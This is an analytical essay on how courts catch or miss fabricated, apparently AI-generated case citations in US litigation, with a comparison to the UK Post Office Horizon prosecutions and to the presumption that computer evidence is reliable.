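A draft order binds nobody until a judge signs it. The parties must then obey it, and an appeal court will start by presuming that it is correct. A trial court's order does not usually bind judges in other cases, but it settles the matter for the parties unless one of them gets it changed, often within a short deadline.

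A signature can also make a false citation look as though someone has checked it. This happened in the California dog custody dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) traces one invented case, *Marriage of Twigg*, to a blogger's article on Reddit about pet custody. A friend sent the article to Munoz, the woman in the dispute, and her cousin and lawyer, Bonar, cited *Twigg* against the man's request. The man's own lawyer then copied *Twigg* and a second invented case into the proposed order, which a court commissioner approved.

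Bonar cited *Twigg* again on appeal. She later explained that she had seen it in the trial court's official record and assumed the citations there "had already been vetted." When the man's lawyer finally objected that the case did not exist, Bonar supplied a decision date and two more references for it, all false. She conceded that they might have come from AI. The court fined her $5,000. It also warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

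### A prosecutor's draft in a murder case

The Georgia Supreme Court confirmed in May 2026 that a judge's order in Hannah Payne's case contained invented citations from a prosecutor. In 2023 a jury convicted Payne of murdering Kenneth Herring, a driver she had chased after seeing a traffic collision. She asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that her trial lawyer should have requested jury instructions on citizen's arrest and the defence of others.

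After a hearing in August 2025, Judge Jewel Scott told the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, to draft an order. Leslie (2026) admitted in *Supplemental Brief of Appellee by the District Attorney* that she had used AI to look for extra cases and had not checked what it produced. On 28 August she emailed a 37-page draft to the judge, the judge's law clerk and Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman. The court filed a 33-page version on 12 September, with a note that the judge had reviewed and edited it.

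Those edits left the false citations in place. Leslie's affidavit lists four cases that did not exist, three real cases with invented quotations and two real cases that did not support the point they were cited for. Two of the invented cases, *Jones v. State* and *Hughes v. State*, appeared on the same page of the order with the same volume and page number, so a careful reader could have become suspicious without opening a legal database. The Supreme Court later found another case in the order that appears not to exist.

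The justices raised the problem on 18 March 2026, six months after the order. Chief Justice Nels Peterson waited until both sides had finished their arguments, then asked Leslie about the citations (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist*, 2026). Leslie said she did not believe they had been in her draft. Nine days later, after the court had ordered her to explain, she admitted using AI.

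The court's opinion mentions no earlier objection from the defence. Leslie's brief lists lawyers from two private firms representing Payne, and Fleischman had received the draft 15 days before the court filed the order. He may have concentrated on the facts and the main legal questions, as a lawyer with limited time reasonably might. The case shows that sending the draft to a capable opponent does not guarantee that anyone will check the citations.

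In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Supreme Court cancelled the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. Payne's conviction remained in place in the meantime. The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished the district attorney's office, although two justices disagreed with the admonishment. It also urged trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

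Peterson has said that lawyers who submit false citations do "relatively minimal" harm as long as judges read the cases cited to them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026). This is a sensible rule for invented cases, since a judge who looks for one will quickly find that it doesn't exist, but it relies on trial judges doing work that proposed orders are partly meant to spare them.

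WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reports that another Georgia court, the Cherokee County Superior Court, has responded by requiring lawyers to disclose when they use AI in filings. A disclosure could prompt a judge to look more closely, but it relies on the lawyer who used the tool and does not check the citations.

### A warning that the judge ignored

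A judge may rely on an invented case even after the opposing side has pointed it out. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) concerns a mother who sought a protective order for her young son, alleging that his father had hit him. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited an invented case, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge that it did not exist.

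The judge denied the protective order and reproduced the passage almost word for word. The ruling changed the mother's first name to "Mother" but repeated a typo, a missing space after a section symbol, which led the appeal court to suspect that the judge had copied and pasted the passage.

The same part of the brief also made a legal error that may have mattered more. California law lists four kinds of abuse, and any one of them is enough. They include intentionally causing bodily injury and putting someone in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. The father's brief treated that fear as a requirement in every case. On that reading, a court could reject a child's claim that his father had hit him if the child had not also shown this fear. The mother's lawyer had pointed out this mistake too.

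In May 2026, some 17 months after the original decision, the appeal court reversed it and sent the case to a different trial judge. Its opinion does not mention AI. The mother had completed the first four of the six steps from error to correction before the judge ruled, but the process failed at the fifth, the hearing.

### Judgments against people who do not respond

In many civil cases nobody is there to give such a warning. If a defendant does not answer a lawsuit or come to court, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff without a contested hearing.

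Default judgment is the usual outcome of debt collection lawsuits in the United States. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that, in places with available data, more than 70 percent of these suits had ended this way over the previous decade. Tenants facing eviction also often fail to appear, though the share varies considerably between courts. Some defendants do not appear because they know they owe the money, while others never receive the papers, do not understand them or cannot take the day off work. A default judgment does not show which of these reasons applied.

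A default does not prove that the plaintiff is right about the law. In US federal courts, the clerk first records that the defendant has not responded. If the plaintiff claims a fixed sum, the clerk can often enter judgment without a judge. In other cases the judge should check that:

- the court has authority over the defendant and the dispute;
- the plaintiff delivered the papers properly;
- the facts alleged, if true, would amount to a valid claim;
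- evidence supports the amount awarded.

State courts, which hear most debt and eviction cases, have their own rules.

When judges apply the third check, they generally accept the plaintiff's factual allegations but decide the legal question themselves. An invented case should be easier to catch than a false account balance, because the judge has to consider the law anyway and can look the case up. An error in the balance can go unnoticed at every step if the creditor's software produced both the claim and its supporting records. A judge with hundreds of similar files may not examine either.

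The second check matters in cases like Shahid's. Watkins cites an earlier Georgia case, *Shuler v. Akpan*, in which the trial court allowed notice by publication and then held a default hearing. The appeal court declined to presume that the trial court had acted correctly, because the record contained no evidence that the plaintiff had first searched for the defendants. The appeal court could examine the record only because someone had appealed.

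### Who notices when the opponent is absent

Few reported cases involve invented citations in a motion that nobody opposed. Such cases may be rare, or they may go undetected. In one example from Beaumont, Texas, a self-represented plaintiff in a default judgment case admitted using AI. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered her to explain apparently invented cases and false statements about having served the defendant, according to Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiff Must Explain Fake Citations In Default Judgment Case* (2025). If the defendant had not received the papers, only the court could have questioned the citations or the statements about service.

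Judges have also found errors themselves in cases where the other side took part. In a Social Security case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2025) found, after the agency had filed its response, that most of the cases cited in the plaintiff's opening brief did not exist, did not support the argument or were misquoted. In Connecticut, a lawyer was defending an employment judgment that a pizzeria owner wanted to overturn. Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* reports that Judge Hall ruled in the lawyer's favour but told him that his filing cited three non-existent cases. The winning side's filing can therefore contain invented citations that did not decide the result.

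In an Alabama case, the judge caught a subtler error, invented quotations attributed to real cases. An insurer had asked for final judgment against several defendants, and Edward May, the lawyer for two of them, opposed the request. He quoted two cases on whether a default judgment against one defendant can count against others who did respond. Judge Harold Mooty searched for the quotations while researching his ruling and found that neither existed. May admitted that he had passed his draft through ChatGPT and another AI tool and had not checked every quotation.

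Both cases were real, so looking up only their names would not have caught this error. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order Against Edward Eugene May, II* (2026) publicly reprimanded May and states that courts have neither the resources nor the duty to do a lawyer's job. That criticism of May is fair, but in a default case the judge's own research may be the only check on the plaintiff's account of the law.

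### Two federal judges and their staff

In two cases from the summer of 2025, the false material came from the judge's own office. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges that October to ask whether AI was involved. In their replies, Neals (2025) in New Jersey and Wingate (2025) in Mississippi blamed the publication of early drafts that had skipped the normal review.

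| | Judge Julien Neals | Judge Henry Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Refused to dismiss shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix | Temporarily stopped Mississippi from enforcing laws on diversity programmes |
| Use of AI | Law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research | Law clerk used Perplexity to help draft the order and summarise public court documents |
| Chambers policy at the time | Spoken ban on generative AI for research and drafting | None described in his letter |
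| Who raised the errors | CorMedix's lawyers | The state defendants |
| Original issued | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Withdrawn or replaced | 23 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 |

The CorMedix opinion cited real decisions but misstated the outcomes of some and credited others with quotations they did not contain. According to Grassley (2025), it also attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made. A defendant without a lawyer might have recognised a false quotation from themselves, but would have needed to look up the court decisions to find the other errors.

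CorMedix had a partner at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, a large law firm, to point out the errors. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that his letter listed the mistakes but did not ask the judge to reconsider the result. He also did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Judge Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

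Mississippi's attorney general has a permanent legal staff, and the state could continue the case after Wingate replaced his order. The office later appealed his rulings to a federal appeals court, News From The States reports. In both cases the losing side raised the errors, as the theory of adversarial procedure would predict.

Neals wrote that withdrawing the opinion quickly had avoided irreparable harm. That is plausible for CorMedix, but the opinion had been public for more than three weeks, and he withdrew it only after the company's lawyers wrote to him. If the same opinion had gone to someone who could not check it, it could have remained in force. Both judges said they removed the faulty rulings from public view partly so that self-represented litigants would not rely on them.

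Both judges also changed how their offices work. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft. His procedure would catch an invented case even if nobody opposed the motion, as long as the staff follow it and do not publish another draft by mistake.

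## Government lawyers' invented citations in California and North Carolina

Kyle Kjoller was in jail in August 2025, facing firearms charges in Nevada County, California. His lawyers filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to decide whether the state is holding someone lawfully. According to Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, the petition challenged the denial of bail. The district attorney's office responded with a brief that contained several invented citations. A year later, the courts were still trying to establish where the citations came from and how many other cases had the same problem.

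### The brief against Kjoller's release

The county public defender's office and Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit legal organisation, filed the petition with California's Third District Court of Appeal on 20 August. Madison Maxwell, a deputy district attorney in her first job after law school, filed an answer on 4 September that cited eight cases. Kjoller's lawyers found that three of the cases did not exist and that three others did not support the point she cited them for, according to the *Kjoller v Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter* (2025), which outside academics sent to the California Supreme Court.

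The volume and page numbers of the invented cases belonged to real decisions on unrelated subjects. One was about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon, another about an arbitration clause, and a third about uninsured motorists. Kjoller's lawyers describe these errors in Santina, White and colleagues (2026), *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*. The reply is one side's account, but much of it rests on court filings and the prosecutors' own statements. Maxwell had also declared under penalty of perjury that she had read the answer and its contents were true.

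The defence reported the problem on 17 September, 13 days after the answer, and asked the court to penalise the district attorney's office. Thomas Angell, the acting public defender, wanted the penalty to include $23,000 in fees for the time spent uncovering the errors, ABA Journal reports. The court refused two days later. The defence tried again on 2 October with more evidence, and the court refused on 20 October.

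Kjoller did better on bail. The appeal court agreed that his detention was unlawful, according to his lawyers, and ordered a new bail hearing, so the prosecution did not win the argument with its invented cases. He was later convicted at trial of illegal possession of firearms, and the false citations had no bearing on that verdict.

The refusals meant that a public defender and a charity had to pay for finding the government's mistakes. In *Noland*, another California appeal court withheld legal fees from lawyers who had not noticed their opponent's fabricated citations. Kjoller's lawyers noticed the fabrications in their case and told the court promptly, but they also received nothing. In *People v. Alvarez*, decided in the same few months, the court fined a defence lawyer $1,500 and referred him to the state bar for citing one non-existent case and misrepresenting others, even though he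 had admitted the errors and apologised.

### Six briefs in four cases

A trial judge had already caught the same office attributing quotations to four cases that did not contain them. The quotations were in a brief that another deputy, Amelia Vogt, had filed in the drug prosecution of Kalen Turner, who wanted the court to exclude evidence. The judge raised the problem at a hearing on 28 August, and the office withdrew the brief that day.

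Kjoller's lawyers later found false citations in the prosecutions of two more defendants, Taylor McGrath and Alvin Mosley. Both men had asked for mental health diversion, which lets a court pause a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. The McGrath brief cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, and Santina and colleagues say that only one was both real and cited accurately throughout. The Mosley brief had nearly identical errors. Maxwell filed amended versions of both briefs in November, but some errors remained.

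| Brief | Filed | Who first raised the errors | Fully corrected, or office asked to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, on excluding evidence | 8 August 2025 | Judge, 28 August | 28 August 2025 |
| McGrath, on diversion | 13 August 2025 | Defence, 30 October | 5 January 2026 |
| Kjoller, on detention | 4 September 2025 | Defence, 17 September | 27 February 2026 |
| Mosley, on diversion | 11 September 2025 | Defence, 12 November | 15 January 2026 |
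| McGrath, amended | 13 November 2025 | Defence, which had raised them in the original | 5 January 2026 |
| Mosley, amended | 13 November 2025 | Defence, which had raised them before and did so again on 9 December | 15 January 2026 |

The prosecutors did not identify any of these briefs themselves. Assistant District Attorney Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, says supervisors warned staff immediately after the Turner hearing and told them to check their old filings. Maxwell had filed the McGrath brief two weeks earlier, but nobody reported it. The office filed the Kjoller and Mosley briefs within two weeks of the warning.

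The defence could connect the cases because one public defender's office represented all four men and could search its own files for other briefs by the same prosecutors. The office therefore had some of the advantages that Galanter attributes to repeat players. Four private lawyers with one client each would have been much less likely to see a pattern, and a defendant representing himself would have had almost no chance of seeing one.

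### The district attorney's position

District Attorney Jesse Wilson at first blamed AI for the errors in only one of the faulty briefs. In The Sacramento Bee's *California Prosecutor Says AI Caused Errors in Criminal Case* (November 2025), he acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI for the Turner filing but attributed the mistakes in the Kjoller and McGrath cases to human error. He said prosecutors had worked in good faith under heavy caseloads and nobody had meant to mislead the court. He also argued that AI's role in one brief did not prove that it had caused every citation error in the others.

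That argument is sound in general, but the explanations Maxwell gave at the time were hard to believe. She told one of Kjoller's lawyers that she had several real cases open in different browser tabs and had mixed up their names and reference numbers. For that to be true, she would have had to be reading about arbitration and uninsured motorists while writing about pretrial detention. At a hearing in the McGrath case, she said she had typed a non-existent case name herself and had put quotation marks around words she meant to italicize.

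The two sides also disagree about whether Stuart threatened the defence. She telephoned Angell the day after the first request for sanctions and asked him to withdraw it. Later that month she emailed him about the rules against frivolous motions and warned that similar ones "may warrant closer scrutiny." Kjoller's lawyers took this as a threat. Stuart denies it, saying she was answering a question and pointing out that an unfounded request for sanctions can itself lead to sanctions. A public defender who must negotiate with the same prosecutors in every other case might well hesitate after such an email, even if Stuart meant it as she says.

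By February 2026 Wilson had changed his position. After the state's highest court ordered him to justify himself, he conceded in his response that the Kjoller brief had "all the markings" of errors made by generative AI. The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* also quotes him saying his office "was not fully prepared" for the risks. Stuart's accompanying declaration attributed the faulty filings to two prosecutors over about four weeks in August and September. This account leaves out the amended versions from November.

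In its response, the office asked the court not to impose sanctions because it had already dealt with the problem. It had adopted a written AI policy, trained its prosecutors, told them to check every reference and started using an AI tool from a legal research company. It had also taken one prosecutor off all casework. These changes would be a reasonable argument against sanctions if the only purpose of sanctions were to make this office more careful. Kjoller's lawyers replied that sanctions also deter other offices and compensate the people who had to find the errors.

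### The office's audit of its own work

The office also said it had reviewed its briefs from the previous 18 months and occasionally found "minor or non-substantive citation issues." It concluded that AI had not caused them and that there was no wider pattern.

Looking for other affected cases is the sixth step from error to correction, and many organisations never attempt it. But the office has not disclosed how many briefs it examined, who examined them or how they decided what caused each error. Angell declared on 30 March that, as far as he knew, prosecutors had not told his office or the trial court which briefs contained the problems. A defence lawyer therefore could not check whether a "minor" error had mattered to a client.

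The office had also misjudged the cause of errors before. In November, Stuart described the McGrath errors as mere inaccuracies and told the court they had been corrected. By February, the office accepted that they looked AI-generated, and it had needed a second round of corrections to remove them all.

Another brief may also contain one of the invented McGrath cases. Maxwell told a judge in November that she had copied the case from a different brief without checking it, but by the end of March the office had not told the defence which brief that was. If her account was wrong, the court had received another false explanation.

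### From two refusals to a referee

Kjoller's lawyers took the refusals to the California Supreme Court. Its *Supreme Court Minutes* (2026) record that on 14 January six justices voted to send the matter back to the appeal court. They told the appeal court to cancel its October refusal and to order the district attorney to explain why the court should not sanction him. They said the appeal court could also appoint a referee, an outside person who hears evidence and reports findings to the court.

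In August 2026, Maxwell argued in a sworn declaration that she should not face sanctions. She said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them any policy or training, and that junior lawyers worked with little supervision. She also said that Stuart had refused to let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise for them. Johnson (2026) reported the declaration in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters.

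Maxwell said that she had used generative AI to edit documents and had not known it could insert non-existent cases. She could not say which errors came from AI, her own drafting or the brain fog she attributed to diabetes. She had resigned from the office in May and moved to the district attorney's office in nearby Sutter County, according to CalMatters.

Maxwell has an interest in sharing the blame, and her account is hard to reconcile with her earlier denials that she had used AI. The office did not immediately respond to Johnson's request for comment. Stuart partly supported Maxwell's account in November 2025, when she declared that Maxwell had alerted her to the McGrath errors as soon as the defence raised them, and that the two of them had decided not to file a correction. This confirms a delay, but Stuart described a joint decision, whereas Maxwell describes a refusal by her supervisor.

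These disagreements are a good reason to have someone question the witnesses. Johnson reported on 20 August that the appeal court had appointed a judge to investigate, but Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* says the court had announced that it intended to appoint a referee. Neither account reports a decision on sanctions, which the defence had first requested 11 months earlier.

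Angell, whose office represents two other defendants, McGrath and Mosley, says the trial court postponed both cases for lengthy periods so that the parties could argue about the citations. A lawyer who finds an invented citation may therefore have to tell the client that challenging it will prolong the prosecution.

### A self-represented man who was a lawyer

In *Fivehouse v. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal case in North Carolina, a man without a lawyer exposed fabricated quotations in the opposing federal attorney's brief, work that took two organisations in Kjoller's case. The attorney gave false explanations for the quotations. The judge also reviewed the attorney's other filings and issued a reprimand in April 2026.

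The litigant who caught the government lawyer's invented quotation was a licensed attorney representing himself. A check seems least likely when a litigant has no lawyer, but this man knew what a quotation from a court decision should look like and how to find the original, so his success is weak evidence of how someone without legal training would fare. A count of such cases by whether the party had a lawyer would wrongly group him with litigants who have no legal training.

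Unlike the audit in Nevada County, the judge's review did not rely on the lawyers who made the errors to look for more of them. It could also cover filings that no opponent had questioned, but it happened only because one opponent knew enough to complain.

### Whether errors are rarer or only less often found

Few government lawyers appear in the records of invented citations. In November 2025, ABA Journal noted that Charlotin's database included only one case involving prosecutors, from Israel. Around the same time, the California Public Defenders Association wrote to the state Supreme Court in support of Kjoller. Its letter, which Santina and colleagues attached to their brief, lists five criminal cases in which courts sanctioned defence lawyers over false citations or ordered them to explain why they should not be sanctioned.

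Prosecutors may make fewer of these errors, since they often have supervisors, colleagues to consult and earlier briefs to reuse. Or they may make just as many, but their opponents find fewer. Lawyers could even be less careful when they expect nobody to check, which would make errors more common against weak opponents than strong ones.

The number of detected cases cannot settle this, for the same reason that it cannot show whether self-represented people or lawyers make more errors. The Nevada County cases show how much detection can vary. Maxwell filed three faulty briefs within a month. In Kjoller's case, where a specialist organisation was helping to answer the brief in an appeal court, the defence raised the errors after 13 days. In the two cases in ordinary trial court proceedings, it took 62 days for Mosley's brief and 78 for McGrath's, which was arguably the worst of the three.

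Three briefs from one prosecutor are weak evidence. The diversion requests were also less urgent, and the McGrath hearing was not until November, so the defence might have checked that brief later anyway. Still, the errors were no rarer in the cases that received less attention, and the defence found them after Kjoller's case gave it a reason to look.

The office's audit could have provided better evidence. If the office had published how many briefs it reviewed, what errors it found and whether anyone had challenged them, others could have compared the true error rate with the detected rate in at least one county.

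### Why so little of the prosecution's law gets tested

The Public Defenders Association's letter cites court statistics showing that California's trial courts disposed of 123,063 felony cases and 315,712 misdemeanour cases in the 2023–24 fiscal year. Of these cases, 98 percent ended before trial, which leaves roughly 9,000 trials. The 98 percent includes dismissals as well as guilty pleas, so it does not show how many people pleaded guilty.

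A defendant who pleads guilty is convicted without the prosecution proving its case at trial, but legal arguments made before the plea can strongly influence the decision to plead. If a judge rules that the prosecution can use a disputed piece of evidence, or that the defendant must stay in jail, a plea offer becomes more attractive. Once the defendant accepts it, neither side has much reason to read the cases that the earlier ruling relied on.

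Bail is often the first thing a court decides, and time is short. The Association says criminal court judges often read the papers shortly before a hearing and announce their ruling from the bench. A defence lawyer can ask for more time to check the prosecution's citations, but a client in custody may have to wait in jail.

A defendant who wants a higher court to review pretrial detention usually has to file a petition like Kjoller's. An appeals court can reject such a petition without giving reasons, which leaves the defendant unable to tell whether the judges relied on an invented case, ignored it or never noticed it.

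Defence offices also have limited time. Nevada County's public defender handles most of the county's criminal cases with eight lawyers, including Angell, and an annual budget of about $3.86 million. The district attorney's budget is about $7.37 million. The budgets are not directly comparable, because prosecutors also handle cases in which the public defender has no client, but they suggest that the district attorney's office can more easily spare time to check citations.

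Suppose a defender receives 200 written prosecution briefs a year, each citing 12 authorities. Checking that every authority exists, at a minute and a half each, would take 60 hours. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the argument, at ten minutes each, would take 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. The quicker check would catch a wholly invented case, but it would have missed three of the six faulty case citations in Kjoller's brief, because those cases were real.

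The defender may also decide that an error is not worth challenging, because accusing a prosecutor of misconduct can damage a relationship that the defender's other clients depend on. One federal judge wrote of the "high likelihood" that lawyers on both sides of a criminal case will meet again. These pressures affect the fourth of the six steps, the formal challenge, even when the defender has completed the first three.

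### Whether judges would catch the errors anyway

One reply is that judges have to get the law right whatever the defence does, so they will look up the prosecution's cases themselves. The Turner case supports this. The judge found invented quotations attributed to real cases, which takes more work than noticing a nonexistent case. The office withdrew the brief before the judge ruled on the evidence.

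The judge was the first to raise the errors in one of the four original briefs, and the defence was first in the other three. The judges in the Kjoller and McGrath cases might have found the errors on their own, so these counts don't give a detection rate for judges. The defence reported the invented citations before the appeal court had ruled on Kjoller's detention, and the day before the hearing in McGrath's case.

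Judges can also miss invented citations. The Georgia judge in Hannah Payne's case edited a prosecutor's draft order but left the invented cases in it. Santina and colleagues argue that judges are more likely to miss them in prosecutors' filings, because courts tend to defer to powerful public agencies. They are arguing for one side, but a busy judge could reasonably check a brief less closely if it came from an office whose work has usually been reliable, especially if the defence has not objected.

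A judge who finds an error will usually deal only with the case at hand. When the judge in the Turner case warned Stuart about AI on 28 August, Maxwell's brief against McGrath had been on file in the same court for 15 days. Another two months passed before the defence pointed out its errors.

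## The British Post Office prosecutions based on Horizon software

Horizon was accounting software and involved no AI. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained it, and the Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999 to record sales and cash. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 branch operators of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 because of Horizon's figures.

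For years the Post Office relied on Horizon data to sue or prosecute people one at a time, and it usually won. Then 555 of them sued the Post Office together, with an investor paying their legal costs, and showed that the software had been unreliable.

### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Subpostmasters ran most branches. They were self-employed and often ran the post office counter inside a shop. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If their count was lower, the Post Office usually treated the difference as a debt. Theft, a mistake at the counter and a software fault could all produce the same shortfall, and the subpostmaster had no way to check how Horizon had reached its figure.

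One well-documented fault came to light in October 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland. The subpostmistress was recording a cash delivery for an outreach branch, a part-time service attached to her main one. When she pressed Enter, the screen did not move on, so she pressed the key again several times. Horizon recorded a new delivery each time.

1. The branch received £8,000 in cash.
2. Horizon recorded the delivery four times: 4 × £8,000 = £32,000.
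3. The cash count was therefore £32,000 − £8,000 = £24,000 lower than Horizon's figure.

No money was missing. Four identical entries are fairly easy to recognise as a mistake. When Fujitsu searched its records, it found 112 similar duplicates over five years, and someone had already corrected 108 of them. Other faults were harder to see. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists them for both the original Horizon and its replacement, Horizon Online, with the years each occurred.

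Subpostmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else was having problems, which made them more likely to blame themselves or their staff. Many paid the shortfall from their savings. Others could not pay, so to open the next day they signed accounts stating that the cash was there. Signing these accounts was itself the crime of false accounting, and many pleaded guilty to it even though no money was missing.

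The Post Office investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself, as English law allows private organisations to do. It therefore decided what evidence to look for and what to give the defence, even though it was also the supposed victim of the thefts.

### The presumption that a computer works

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the minister Sarah Sackman summed up the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

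The law used to demand more. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer document had to show two things:

- there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate;
- the computer had been operating properly, or any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this section without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the presumption applied instead from 2000. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the change because prosecutions could fail simply for not meeting the technical requirements.

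The old rule, section 69, could exclude reliable evidence over a formality, but courts could also accept very little proof that a computer was working. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could likewise have called a Fujitsu employee to vouch for Horizon, so keeping section 69 might not have prevented the convictions.

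Formally, the presumption leaves the burden of proof with the prosecution. Once a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But a subpostmaster needed some evidence of a fault to show this, and the best evidence was in Fujitsu's records. The prosecution did not have to produce those records as part of its own case. The defence had to know that they existed, ask for them and persuade a judge that they mattered. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) reports that judges often refuse such requests.

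### Two defendants without the error log

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington in northern England, had no lawyer when the Post Office took him to court over a shortfall of about £26,000. He argued that Horizon was at fault, but he lost the civil case in 2007. An order to pay £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him.

Seema Misra was better able to defend herself. She ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, from 2005 until January 2008, when auditors found that it was about £74,600 short. She admitted false accounting but denied theft. At her trial in October 2010 she had a barrister and an expert witness, the computer scientist Charles McLachlan.

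McLachlan could suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but he could not test most of them. The defence received transaction records for only part of Misra's time at the branch and never received Fujitsu's log of known errors. Her lawyers asked the court to stop the case because of the missing material, and the court refused. A Fujitsu engineer who knew the system well gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

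Documents later disclosed to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office's lawyers received a Fujitsu note three days before the trial began about a newly discovered fault, the "receipts and payments mismatch". This fault, the first on the High Court's list, could remove a discrepancy from the branch's own screen while leaving it in the Post Office's central records. People who met to discuss it had noted that it could affect legal cases where branches disputed Horizon's figures.

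The fault was in Horizon Online, which Misra's branch had not used while she ran it, so it could not have caused her shortfall. Evidence of it would still have helped her, because the prosecution was asking the jury to trust Horizon's figures, and the fault had recently made Horizon give a branch and the Post Office different ones. Misra had notice of the case against her, suspected Horizon, and had a lawyer and an expert, but she had no means of checking the system's figures.

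Her conviction also helped the Post Office in other cases. One of its lawyers told colleagues he hoped it would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon. The Post Office was what Galanter called a repeat player. It could use one victory against many later opponents, each of whom had to start again without the error log.

The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction in April 2021, along with 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. The Post Office had treated each shortfall as a proven loss, leaving the accused to show that no money was missing.

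### How much the presumption was to blame

The legal presumption that computers are reliable may have mattered less in these trials than critics suggest. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the website Post Office Scandal, says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone cited the presumption. In a press release, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and noted that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. It also accepted that a change could help defendants question computer evidence.

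The two explanations are compatible. A rule can influence a trial without anyone mentioning it, because lawyers prepare the evidence they expect to need. If the Post Office had expected to have to prove in every contested case that Horizon worked, it would have had to ask Fujitsu about known faults, and the defence could have questioned the answers. The Post Office could still have withheld what it learned. Misra's case suggests that access to the error log would have helped a defendant more than a change in the burden of proof alone.

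### *Bates v Post Office*

The group litigation order, which lets a court manage many similar claims together, dates from 22 March 2017 (High Court, 2019). The lead claimant was Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster from Wales, and the group grew to 555 people. Therium, a litigation funder, paid for the case in return for a share of any money the claimants won.

The judge, Peter Fraser, held a first trial about the subpostmasters' contracts and ruled mostly in their favour in March 2019. A second trial examined Horizon. During that trial, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down. He refused, and the Court of Appeal denied the Post Office permission to appeal.

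The claimants also obtained the documents that Misra's lawyers had lacked. Fujitsu kept a "known error log", which described faults and how support staff should deal with them, and separate records of individual incidents. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. Once the claimants had it, their expert, Jason Coyne, could match faults to dates and branches and read what Fujitsu's engineers had written about them at the time. McLachlan could only suggest possibilities when he had addressed much the same question.

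The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, relied partly on statistics to argue that faults were too rare to explain more than a small part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected that analysis. An average over all branches is a poor guide because a fault can be rare across the network and still account for one branch's entire shortfall.

Fraser published his findings on 16 December 2019. He found that:

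- faults in both versions of Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on many occasions;
- the original version was not "remotely robust";
- Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

The High Court judge compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to maintaining that the earth is flat. He was so concerned about evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases that he referred it to the Director of Public Prosecutions. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by the claimants' barristers, concludes that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence to support it.

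| Case | Lawyer and expert | Known error log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castleton, 2007 | No lawyer | Not available | Lost and went bankrupt |
| Misra, 2010 | Both | Not available | Convicted of theft |
| *Bates*, 2019 | Both, with outside funding | Disclosed | Court found Horizon unreliable |

By 2019 the claimants also had years of journalism and investigation to draw on, and their judge spent months on the software, while Misra's jury trial lasted less than two weeks. The difference in standards of proof cannot explain Misra's conviction, because the criminal standard is higher than the civil one and should have favoured her.

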